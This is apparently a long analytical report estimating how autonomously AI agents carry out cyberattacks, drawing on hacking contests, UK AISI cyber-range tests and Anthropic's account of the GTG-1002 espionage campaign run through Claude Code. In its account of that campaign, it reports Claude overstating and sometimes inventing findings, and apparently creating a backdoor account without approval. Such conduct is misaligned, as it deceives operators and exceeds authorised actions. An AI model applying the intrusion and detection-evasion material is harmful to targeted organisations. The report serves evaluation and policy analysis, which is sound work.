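Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams had a 3.2 times higher solve rate than human-only teams, but the raw results suggest a ratio of about 2.7. AI teams were 1.6 times as likely to solve at least one challenge, and among teams that did, they solved 1.7 times as many (27 per cent of the challenges compared with 16). Multiplying these two ratios gives about 2.7. Hack The Box instead divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate for each challenge and averaged the results, which gives a lot of influence to challenges that few people solved. For example, if AI teams solve one challenge 40 per cent of the time and human-only teams 20 per cent, and the rates on another are 5 and 1 per cent, the average of the two ratios is 3.5, although the AI teams solved only 2.1 times as many challenges.

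The AI teams' advantage shrank among better teams. It was 2.84 times for the top quarter of each group, 2.3 for the top tenth and 1.69 for the top twentieth. Hack The Box takes this as a sign that elite people already have the skills that AI supplies to others. Some narrowing is unavoidable, because if strong human teams solve half the challenges, no AI team can do more than twice as well. The 1.69 figure is based on only about six AI teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

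Results on speed are less consistent. In the report, AI teams were 43 per cent faster across all teams that solved challenges, and about four times as fast among the top 5 per cent. In Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, which also covers the report, the AI teams were slightly slower on average. According to a Hack The Box press release, the lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower because they often got stuck in unproductive loops. Like RAND's completion times, all these comparisons are weakened by covering only teams that succeeded.

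It is also unclear how much of the AI teams' work the agents did. Hack The Box describes the teams as "AI-augmented" and working with human oversight. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025), who came fifth among the AI teams, describes a purely supervisory role and says the agent needed no manual intervention. But 0ca also lists five of about 30 solved challenges under "human-in-the-loop", and urged the agents to try new approaches when they gave up. A CSAW judge would probably have classed this entry as hybrid.

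The laboratory tests by Hugglestone and colleagues involved even less human input. The operator sent the word "Continue" about every ten minutes and never gave a hint. Under a broad definition of intervention, an hour-long run would still include several.

Organisers of Project Nightfall, the company's 2026 event for business security teams, could identify agents by their accounts. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports 93 agent accounts on 54 teams, of which 46 were active. The agents submitted 4.2 per cent of the flags and earned 4.6 per cent of the points. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had an agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75. The company points out that this does not prove the agents caused the stronger performance, since good teams may have adopted them sooner.

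The 4.2 per cent is a share of flags, not of the work. The AI got no credit if a person solved a challenge with a chatbot and submitted the flag from their own account, but it got full credit if an agent submitted the flag after an hour of human guidance. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* covers Project Nightfall, but its title refers to the 36 to 32 result from NeuroGrid the year before. Project Nightfall did not compare human-only teams with AI teams.

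### Separate challenges and full scores

The format of the contests limits what they show about a complete intrusion. The organisers choose the target and supply the files or the address to attack, so entrants never have to select a victim and do little reconnaissance. After finding a flag, a team usually moves on to an unrelated problem, where it doesn't need what it learned about the previous system. Because an intruder has to get through every phase of an intrusion, an agent that solves 12 of 17 separate challenges would probably complete a much smaller share of full intrusions.

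Contests are also becoming less able to separate the best teams. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, studied six years of results from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's contest for students and other learners. In 2026, the top 50 teams all solved every challenge, and the median time before somebody solved a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes in 2025 to five. Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause, although their data do not show who used it for which challenge.

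Mayoral-Vilches, whose company's agent CAI came first among the AI teams at NeuroGrid, argues that jeopardy contests have become a "solved game" for well-built agents and proposes replacing them with contests in which teams attack each other while defending their own systems. He has a product to promote, and CAI captured only 41 of NeuroGrid's 45 flags, while the best human team solved every challenge. Still, fixed puzzles don't test whether an agent can adapt when somebody tries to stop it, and a contest with active opponents would.

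### Whether a person helps a strong agent

The William & Mary and IBM study contains evidence for both sides of this dispute. Its best agents beat most human teams, even though many team members had access to the same models. The researchers think the agents did this by directing their own work instead of waiting for good prompts. Hugglestone and colleagues also see a person copying commands and results back and forth as a bottleneck, and they designed their system to work without one.

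The researchers then asked the developers of the winning agent to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time with a person who could step in. They solved two more, which raised the score from 4,900 to 5,700 points and would have put the agent ahead of every human team. On one of them, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its test machine lacked. A person experienced in reverse engineering told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking more widely through the program, and the agent did the rest of the work.

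In HAS-Bench's terms, the rescue rate was two out of five, or 40 per cent. This probably overstates what the human help added, because the agent also got another try and was never given the same extra time without help. The help came from the agent's developers, who knew its weaknesses better than most operators would, and at least one intervention only repaired a problem with the test environment.

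Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of help. Novices who controlled each step with vague prompts probably slowed the AI down, while an expert who watched an agent and intervened when it was stuck could redirect it without slowing it much. CSAW's results fit this explanation. Hybrid teams solved more challenges overall than autonomous ones, but they solved fewer of the web challenges, and there were only five such teams in total.

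Hack The Box claims that its findings show "Human-AI hybrid models win", but NeuroGrid had no separate group of unsupervised agents. Its comparison between AI teams and human-only teams can show that AI helps people, but showing that people help AI would require such a group.

Better agents may need people to step in less often. An agent that notices it is repeating itself and changes its approach would no longer need a person for that, though it might still need one to supply a blocked file or make a judgement about the target. The best agents in the William & Mary and IBM study used 2025 models. The 2026 agents that solved RAND's challenges needed a person only to work around hung processes, but those challenges may have been too easy to show where an expert would still make a difference.

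Xi and colleagues plan to have the same teams work both with and without an agent running alone, which would separate the effect of autonomy from the skill of the team. Organisers could also measure how much an expert's help adds after an agent fails a challenge. They would randomly choose half of the failed attempts to get an expert's help and give the other half the same extra time and money without it. If both groups then succeeded equally often, the expert's help would have been no more useful than another attempt.

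## Simulated networks attacked without a human operator

Cyber ranges test whether an agent can use what it learned on one machine to reach the next, which contests leave out. Testers give the agent access to a simulated network and a goal, then leave it alone until it finishes or uses up its budget. The score measures how far the agent got, usually by counting the steps of a known attack that it completed.

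### How The Last Ones works

UK AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets, which are sections that firms keep separate to slow intruders down. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts without login details and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. The attack's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, an average of about 38 minutes per step.

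Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The model rereads the record of the run every time it acts, so if the record averages 100,000 tokens, the model can take about 1,000 actions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up that AISI's range tests closely matched. When the record passes 130,000 tokens, the model replaces the older part with a summary, which reduces token use but can omit a detail that matters later. The agent learns whether it has completed the whole task, but it gets no signal of partial progress.

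### Results from April to July 2026

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten runs of a simulated network attack and never finished it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of its ten runs.

Mythos Preview's runs varied widely around their average of 22 steps. The ten runs total 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three complete runs.

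A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which covered AISI's first report on GPT-5.5, gives two of ten for that model.) With so few runs, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent. The two versions of Mythos Preview could be equally good at The Last Ones and have produced different results by chance.

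AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview had improved. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The earlier version could not complete the range, and the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did not get as far. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got no further. Overall, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $85 a run, a model that finished three times in ten would cost less than $300 per captured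 network. AISI expects the same work to take an expert half a week.

A small improvement at each step can greatly increase the share of runs an agent completes. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that a run ends at the first failed step. To finish 30 per cent of its runs, the agent needs a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step, because 0.963³² is about 0.30. To finish 60 per cent, it needs 98.4 per cent. The completion rate doubles when the failure rate per step falls from 3.7 to 1.6 per cent, a change that would be hard to notice in a test of single steps.

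The steps in The Last Ones are probably not equally hard. If every step had a success rate of 96.3 per cent, failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but Mythos Preview's seven failed runs averaged about 18. This suggests that the early steps are easier than the later ones. The calculation is only a rough check, because seven runs is a small sample and agents can retry a step.

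### Why 16 steps out of 32 is not a 50 per cent autonomy share

In the run where Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps, nobody did the other 16. The agent issued every command but failed to take over the network, so 16 out of 32 measures its progress rather than its share of the work.

The number of steps an agent completes could be turned into an autonomy share if a person finished the job, but the share would depend on what the person had to do. Suppose an agent stalls at step 17 of 32. If that was the only step it couldn't manage, a specialist could do it and hand the rest back to the agent, which would end up doing 31 steps, or 97 per cent. If the agent couldn't do any of the later steps either, the specialist would have to do steps 17 to 32, and the agent's share would be 50 per cent. The record of the stalled run would look the same in both cases, so testers would have to restart the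 agent past step 17 to tell them apart, as they do in tests that give it an expert's answer for one phase.

The earlier Mythos Preview's failure at Cooling Tower is an example of this problem. AISI built that range to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result showed almost nothing about its ability to attack that equipment.

AISI also points out that the record of a run does not show why an agent stalled. The agent may have lacked the technical skill for a particular step, or it may have lost track of a long operation even though it could do each step. The difference matters to an attacker because a specialist can help with a hard step in an hour, whereas an agent that forgets what it has found needs somebody to watch it throughout.

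GPT-5.5's results suggest that an attack's length and the need to link its steps add to the difficulty of the steps themselves. Once AISI removed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved, on every attempt, all six single tasks that AISI estimates would take an expert at least eight hours each. On The Last Ones, it failed seven times out of ten, even with a budget of 100 million tokens. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the same pattern in other models, which did well at single tasks but failed when they had to put them in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. But if such tests miss an agent's failures to link tasks, they would more naturally overestimate what it can do alone.

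The steps also take different amounts of work. Suppose an expert needs 15 minutes for each of the first 16 steps and an hour for each of the last 16. An agent that stops halfway has done 50 per cent of the steps but only four of the 20 hours of work, or 20 per cent. If the slow steps came first, the first 16 steps would be 80 per cent of the work. Counting steps also rewards an agent for following the designers' route. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) instead counts the machines the agent gained complete control of. The agent's route then doesn't affect the score, but a printer counts as much as the server that holds the pump design.

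Irregular has proposed scoring a scenario with an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. This method gives credit for alternative routes, but only those the designers thought of. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the company's method of scoring single tasks to whole operations, which can take an expert weeks or months, so a 20-hour range simulates a short intrusion by comparison.

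### How the budget changes the distance

AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and expects it would have gone further with a larger budget. A run that ends at step 20 because the tokens ran out therefore gives only a lower bound on how far the agent can get. McFadyen and colleagues compare testing with a small token budget to judging a human expert under severe time pressure. They recommend publishing a curve of results against tokens used, to show what attackers could do at different levels of funding, from poor to rich.

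A low token limit can also make successive models look more alike than they are. In several of the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a comparison at a low limit missed part of the improvement. AISI still uses the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its single tasks, because without it the newest models succeed so often that the tasks can't be used to tell them apart. Results under the limit are comparable over time, but they understate what an attacker could get from the same model.

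AISI uses those single tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time an expert would need, that the model can complete 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can no longer measure their horizons well, because its longest task takes 12 hours and both models solve nearly all the long tasks. The time horizon and the range score both measure how far an agent gets alone, but the horizon is based on self-contained problems, so it leaves out the difficulty of moving from one machine to the next.

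An attacker with a fixed budget can also choose between one long run and several short ones. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, splitting the budget helped least when the agent worked in an environment that keeps its state, such as a software project. They did not test this on the range, but a company network also keeps its state, and an agent that starts again has to repeat the early steps.

### What people still supply

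Nobody helps the agent during a run, so the number of interventions is zero. People did a lot of work before it started, however:

- They chose the target and the goal. AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack.
- They gave the agent a connection to the network. AISI's ranges begin after initial access.
- They built the network and put the weaknesses in it. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page advertising the security company's services, quotes AISI's thanks for designing and building its ranges.
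- They supplied the tools and the scaffolding.
- They paid for the tokens and decided when a run had to end.

An attacker would also have to choose a target, pay for tokens and set up some scaffolding, though the scaffolding can be simple. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques so that others could reproduce them. Starting with initial access spares the agent much more work. Google's specialists estimated that reconnaissance and preparing the intruder's tools together took 55 per cent of the effort in thirteen famous attacks, and most of that work comes before the point where The Last Ones begins. Even an agent that finished the range every time would not have shown that it could do more than about half of the work in such attacks, although an attacker who buys stolen login details could also skip much of the early work.

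The designers also made sure that a route to the end exists, a guarantee that no real intruder has. An intruder who has found nothing in the pump manufacturer's network after ten hours has to decide whether to keep looking or try another company. An agent in a range never faces that choice, and one that always keeps looking will score well. Against real companies, an agent that persistent could use up its budget on a network with no way through.

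### Ranges without defenders

AISI's ranges have no active defenders and lack the defensive software that many companies use. An agent is also not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore limits its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks that the attacker has already entered.

In a defended network, somebody may also notice the attack at any step. Suppose that detection ends the operation and is equally likely at each of the 32 steps. The last column of the table assumes an agent that, like the newer Mythos Preview, finishes 60 per cent of its runs when nobody is watching.

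| Chance of detection at each step | Chance of staying unnoticed for 32 steps | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 1% | 72% | 43% |
| 2% | 52% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

Raising the chance of detection from 2 to 5 per cent per step cuts the agent's chance of success by more than half. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success. The table probably overstates attackers' success in one respect, because an agent may need dozens of commands to complete a step and each one can raise an alarm. But it doesn't account for real security teams often receiving more alarms than they can investigate, which helps attackers.

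The evidence on how easily defenders notice today's agents is mixed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a judgement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The centre published it on 30 March 2026, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the ranges that Liu and colleagues built, agents sometimes got past a single machine's defences but left warning signals. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect future agents to vary their behaviour and blend in with companies' own AI agents.

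An agent has no reason to be careful in a range without penalties, so its noisiness there is weak evidence of how quiet it could be. Quietness needs a separate test, and Irregular included one in a set of short tasks it ran on GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model released in September 2026. Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent at simulated network attacks and 52 per cent at evading detection. If that gap holds in whole operations, a score from an undefended range will overstate what an agent can do against a company that watches its network.

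Adding defenders to a range makes the results harder to compare. Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests cost much more and that the outcome depends on the defenders' skill. To compare models fairly, testers would have to use the same defenders for each one, but a human team learns from each attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also includes runs without defenders, in which the agent took control of both test networks. Those runs can serve as a baseline for measuring how much a defender reduces the agent's success on the same network. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

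### The International AI Safety Report's judgement

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, concluded that AI agents could not reliably carry out long attack sequences without people. Results for Opus 4.6, a model from the same month, fit that conclusion, since it completed half of The Last Ones on average and never finished. The conclusion held as a description of what was possible for about two months, and by May two models had finished a sequence of 32 steps without help.

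The claim has held up better as a statement about reliability. Even the newer Mythos Preview failed four times in ten on a network without defenders, consistent with Liu and colleagues' findings in June. But not every attacker needs a reliable agent. A criminal with access to 20 weak networks would expect an agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time to capture six of them.

*Sovereign by necessity?*, published in August, claims that autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended company network is no longer confined to a small set of closed models. AISI's July results do not support this for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro. A newer open model might have caught up with the closed models, and AISI planned to test one, Kimi K3, once its developer released it for download.

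### Safety thresholds that mention human involvement

Some of the thresholds at which AI companies promise stronger safeguards depend on how much human help a model needs. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on weaknesses unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention". It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

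Only the second route requires a complete intrusion. Under the first, a model could be Critical if it invented new ways into protected systems without human help, even if it depended on people for the rest of the intrusion. Finishing The Last Ones every time would not be enough to make a model Critical, because the target in that test is not well protected.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High, the level below Critical. After early tests of Astra in August, OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached Critical, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time a model had reached that level.

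The most relevant evidence is an exercise in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in which experts could only supervise for safety and check the results. OpenAI explains that when people and agents look for weaknesses together, the person usually steers the research, suggests ideas, points the agent at a part of the software they know and keeps it out of dead ends. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, and could run up to 64 helper agents at once.

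Astra broke out of a well-protected browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

The request to adapt the browser attack was an intervention by a broad definition, because the experts had noticed a difference that affected whether the attack would work in practice and told the model to deal with it. But they gave no hint about how, and an attacker would have discovered the problem as soon as the attack failed on a real browser. The request was closer to setting a new goal than to rescuing the model, so it does little to weaken the evidence that Astra worked alone.

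The evidence that Astra can do this against "many" systems is weaker. OpenAI did not name the products, and the expert exercise it describes covered a browser and an operating system. In Irregular's broader tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes involved previously unknown weaknesses in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. "Hardened" may mean different things in the two sets of tests, and only OpenAI's tests gave the model web access. The designation seems reasonable as a precaution, but outsiders cannot check how many systems it is based on.

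The closest evidence on complete attacks comes from Irregular's ten long scenarios, which test planning, adaptation and recovery from failures, according to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved nine of them at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six. Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for Sol. The average rate is the better guide to what an attacker could expect from a single attempt, because the count of nine allows several tries at each scenario.

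OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the Critical level to the public in looser terms, as the ability to attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed an expert to correct it at every tenth step would fit that description but fail a test that allowed no human intervention.

The difference matters because a little human help can keep many agents running. If each agent needed a 15-minute correction after every ten hours of work, one expert could support up to 40 at once.

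## The 2025 espionage campaign said to be 80 to 90 per cent AI-run

Researchers can watch every command in a simulated network, but they can seldom see who did what in a real intrusion. A campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 is a partial exception, because the intruders ran it through the company's own Claude Code. Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, is the source of the 80 to 90 per cent figure.

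Anthropic calls the intruders GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored them. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

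### Who did what in the six phases

The operators first built what Anthropic calls a framework, software that gave tasks to several copies of Claude, tracked the results and moved the operation from one phase to the next. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases, similar to those in the pump case.

| Phase | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing a target | Almost nothing | Picked the organisation and entered it into the framework |
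| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets at once and listed hundreds of services | Gave the initial direction |
| 3. Finding and testing weaknesses | Found weaknesses, prepared and tested ways to use them, wrote up the results | Approved the start of the actual exploitation |
| 4. Stolen credentials and lateral movement | Collected login details, worked out what each one opened, mapped the internal network | Reviewed the login details and authorised their use |
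| 5. Data collection | Searched databases, extracted data, sorted it by intelligence value | Approved the final scope of the extraction |
| 6. Documentation and handover | Recorded everything it had found and done | Planned the next steps and, it seems, passed the access on to other teams |

Counting only phases finished without a person, the AI's share would be two out of six, for reconnaissance and documentation. Even reconnaissance is doubtful. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that Claude listed what it had found and waited for a person to review the list before going on to the next step.

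Anthropic reports that the AI worked most independently in data collection, near the end of an intrusion, but agents in AISI's ranges tended to get stuck in the later steps. The difference may be partly because the group could collect data only from networks where the earlier phases had succeeded. Those were probably the more weakly defended networks, where an agent needs less help.

### The decision points

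People approved the AI's work at three main points: before it began exploiting a weakness, before it used stolen credentials to move through the network, and before the group decided what data to take and keep. In its shorter web post, Anthropic estimates four to six critical decision points per campaign. Choosing the target, reviewing the reconnaissance and approving access to especially sensitive systems would bring the total to six.

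"Per campaign" probably means per target, since the company also describes Claude as working on several campaigns at once. That would make at most 180 human decisions across 30 targets. The total was probably much lower, because the group got into only a few of the networks and the later approvals were needed only for those.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI searched a database, created an account that would let the group return, downloaded the results and sorted them before a person reviewed the findings and approved what to extract. A new account can give an intruder away, and the AI apparently decided to create this one alone, unless the operators had built that step into the framework. If the download moved the files out of the victim's network, the data had been stolen before anyone approved the extraction. MITRE, whose catalogue has an entry on the campaign, treats such copies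 as preparation for extraction, which would leave the final decision with the person.

Anthropic doesn't report how often an operator refused, so the approvals may have been formalities or may have prevented many mistakes.

The group's working hours suggest that it depended quite heavily on its operators. According to CyberScoop, the logs show activity mostly between nine and six, none at weekends and apparently none on a Chinese holiday. The article cites this as a sign of the group's nationality. Those hours cover only 45 of the 168 in a week, and an agent that needed no people could have worked through the other 123. The operators may have wanted to watch the agent, or it may have been waiting for their approval.

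### Where the 80 to 90 per cent comes from

In the full report, Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out about 80 to 90 per cent of all "tactical work" independently, based on the operation's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity. At the operation's peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Software must have issued these, because nobody can type that fast.

The speed rules out a person typing each command, but it doesn't yield a percentage. An ordinary scanner also sends many requests per second. And if the company had simply counted requests, the AI's share would almost certainly have been above 99 per cent, since half a dozen approvals are negligible next to thousands of requests. Somebody at Anthropic must therefore have made a further judgement to arrive at 80 to 90, and the company hasn't published how. (The web post originally claimed thousands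 of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this a day later.)

Anthropic also noticed that Claude read much more data than it wrote, and concludes that the AI was analysing stolen information itself instead of explaining it to a person. This is weaker evidence, because a person asking for a one-line answer about a long document would produce the same pattern.

The company has also given the figure as a share of different things. The full report says the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the "total effort". The web post says the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign". In PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, the reporter noticed the change from "tactical operations" to the campaign and could not tell whether the two meant the same thing. In December 2025, Logan Graham, who leads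 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, estimated under oath that the group had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work that previously required people, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

According to the full report, people contributed at most 20 per cent of the total effort, so the AI did at least 80 per cent of it. The report also puts the AI's share of the tactical work at no more than 90 per cent. Both can be true only if tactical work made up at least 80 ÷ 90, or 89 per cent, of the total effort. That would leave no more than 11 per cent for everything else, including choosing targets and building the framework, which is hard to reconcile with Klein's description of the framework as the hardest part of the system and the one that took the most human work. "Total effort" more likely meant the effort during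 the operation, once the framework existed.

Graham's version is the closest to a share of skilled working hours, so it is the most useful for estimating how many more intrusions a group could carry out. Klein told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten people. If one operator does the work of ten, the AI has taken over 90 per cent of the hours, while at 80 per cent one operator does the work of five. Klein's estimate therefore fits the top of the range, although it may be the same judgement expressed differently.

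### Recomputing the share from the time tables

Anthropic gives times for the AI and the operator in two examples, which allow a rough check of the 80 to 90 per cent figure. In one, the AI found a weakness, prepared a way to use it and entered the network. In the other, it extracted the contents of a database.

| Example | AI's time | Operator's time | Lowest possible share | Short with short, long with long | Highest possible share |
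|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 86% | 96–97% | 99% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 86% | 95–96% | 99% |

The lowest share, 86 per cent, combines the AI's shortest time with the operator's longest, which gives 60 minutes out of 70. The highest combines four hours of AI work with two minutes of the operator's time, or six hours with five minutes. Quick jobs probably needed only short reviews, so the middle column is the best guess, and its figures are above Anthropic's 80 to 90 per cent.

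The AI's share would fall to 80 per cent only if the operator spent 15 minutes for every hour the AI worked, which is more than in any combination in the table. Anthropic must therefore have counted human work that the examples leave out, or measured the share in something other than time. The company does not explain how typical the two examples are.

The AI's four hours don't measure how much skilled work it did, since a specialist might have needed two hours or twenty for the same tasks. Even at two hours, ten minutes of review would leave the AI with 92 per cent of the work. The share stays high because the operator spends so few minutes in these examples. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the table lists all the human work.

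### Human work outside the figure

The largest omission is probably the work of building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that an operator entered a target and clicked a button, but that people first had to build the system behind the button. They also had to connect Claude to the scanners and other tools it used, which takes programming skill and planning.

An invented intrusion shows how much this could matter. It consists of the two tasks in Anthropic's examples, with every time at the middle of its range, so the AI works for 6.5 hours and the operator for 18.5 minutes, which makes the AI's share 95 per cent. If the operator also spends an hour checking the AI's claims, the share drops to 83 per cent, inside Anthropic's range. If the framework also took 300 hours to build and the group uses it on 30 targets, that adds ten hours of human work per target, and the share drops to 36 per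 cent. If the group uses it on 300 targets instead, that adds only one hour per target, and the share is 74 per cent.

The hour of checking and the 300 hours of building are guesses, and the calculation treats an hour of the AI's time as equal to an hour of a person's. If each AI hour replaced three hours of skilled work, the AI's share for 30 targets would be 63 per cent instead of 36. The example still shows that a group's first campaign with a new framework can be mostly human work and its tenth mostly automatic, even if the AI behaves identically in both.

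People also appear to have done work after the AI had finished. Anthropic found signs that the group handed lasting access to other teams once it had collected the intelligence it wanted. Those teams might have spent months in a victim's network, and Anthropic could see their work only if they also used Claude. For the same reason, the estimate excludes anything the operators did by hand on their own machines or with another company's model. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the testing company Irregular, warns that a capable group can spread its work over several AI providers so that none of them sees more than a fragment, but it doesn't claim that GTG-1002 did this.

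Leaving out the choice of targets is fair if the aim is to estimate how much labour the AI replaced, because a spy agency has to choose its targets with or without AI. Leaving out the framework is harder to justify, because the group would not have needed it without the AI. All the omitted work belongs in the total if the claim is that an AI ran 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign".

### The cost of checking the AI's false claims

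Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, according to Anthropic. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to validate all its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Irregular interprets Anthropic's report to mean that the checking also slowed the campaign and limits how far an intruder can leave an agent unsupervised, but it gives no measurement of the delay.

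If a fraction p of the AI's claims is true and the operator can't tell which, he has to check 1/p claims on average to find each true one. In the pump case, an agent might report 40 logins as working. If each takes three minutes to check, the operator spends two hours checking them all. That is four minutes per real login if 30 of them work, and twelve if only ten do.

Software could do some of this checking, such as trying a login to see whether it works, though failed attempts may alert the victim. Judging whether a document is valuable is much harder to automate. Somebody who knows the pump business has to recognise that a "secret" drawing also appears in the manufacturer's brochure. An intruder who wants something specific therefore needs people with the right knowledge, even if the agent never misreports a password.

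Checking the agent's report also catches only false claims, not omissions. If the agent overlooks the server that holds the pump design, the operator would have to search the network himself to notice. Anthropic describes the AI's exaggerations but does not say what it missed, and those omissions may well have been important at the targets where the group failed.

The review times in Anthropic's examples also seem too short for careful validation. The AI listed hundreds of services at some targets, and reviewing 200 in ten minutes would leave three seconds for each. The operators may have looked only at the few findings the AI recommended. Or they may have done the careful checking where Anthropic couldn't see it, in which case people did more of the work than Anthropic estimated.

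The more damage a mistake would do to an intrusion, the more closely people need to check the AI agent's work. Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, argues in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (2025) that thieves with many possible victims can tolerate an agent that sometimes fails, while spies with one irreplaceable target cannot. He therefore expects China and North Korea to adopt such agents sooner than Western intelligence agencies will.

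### How MITRE and Congress recorded the campaign

MITRE's entry lists 26 techniques from its catalogue for the campaign. The intruders used Claude Code for 22 of them, or 85 per cent. The other four cover the group's use of stolen credentials and the steps it took to equip itself, such as obtaining tools and servers.

The match with Anthropic's 80 to 90 per cent is a coincidence. MITRE took nearly all its information from Anthropic's report, so the entry is not independent evidence. The percentage also depends on how finely the catalogue divides an attack, and eleven of the 22 techniques are different ways of gathering information about a target. The list omits choosing the victim and passing the access to other teams, and it mentions a person's approval under only one technique, the extraction of data. The entry's summary describes all the activity as taking place at about 30 organisations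 and leaves out that the group got into only a handful. Read alone, MITRE's version exaggerates both the success and the autonomy of the campaign.

American politicians described the campaign in different ways, although their descriptions trace back to the same Anthropic report. The House Committee on Homeland Security called it "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" in the headline of *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Three weeks later, at the hearing where Graham testified, the subcommittee chairman Josh Brecheen said that such attacks could now run with little or no human interaction.

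### The critics and the replies

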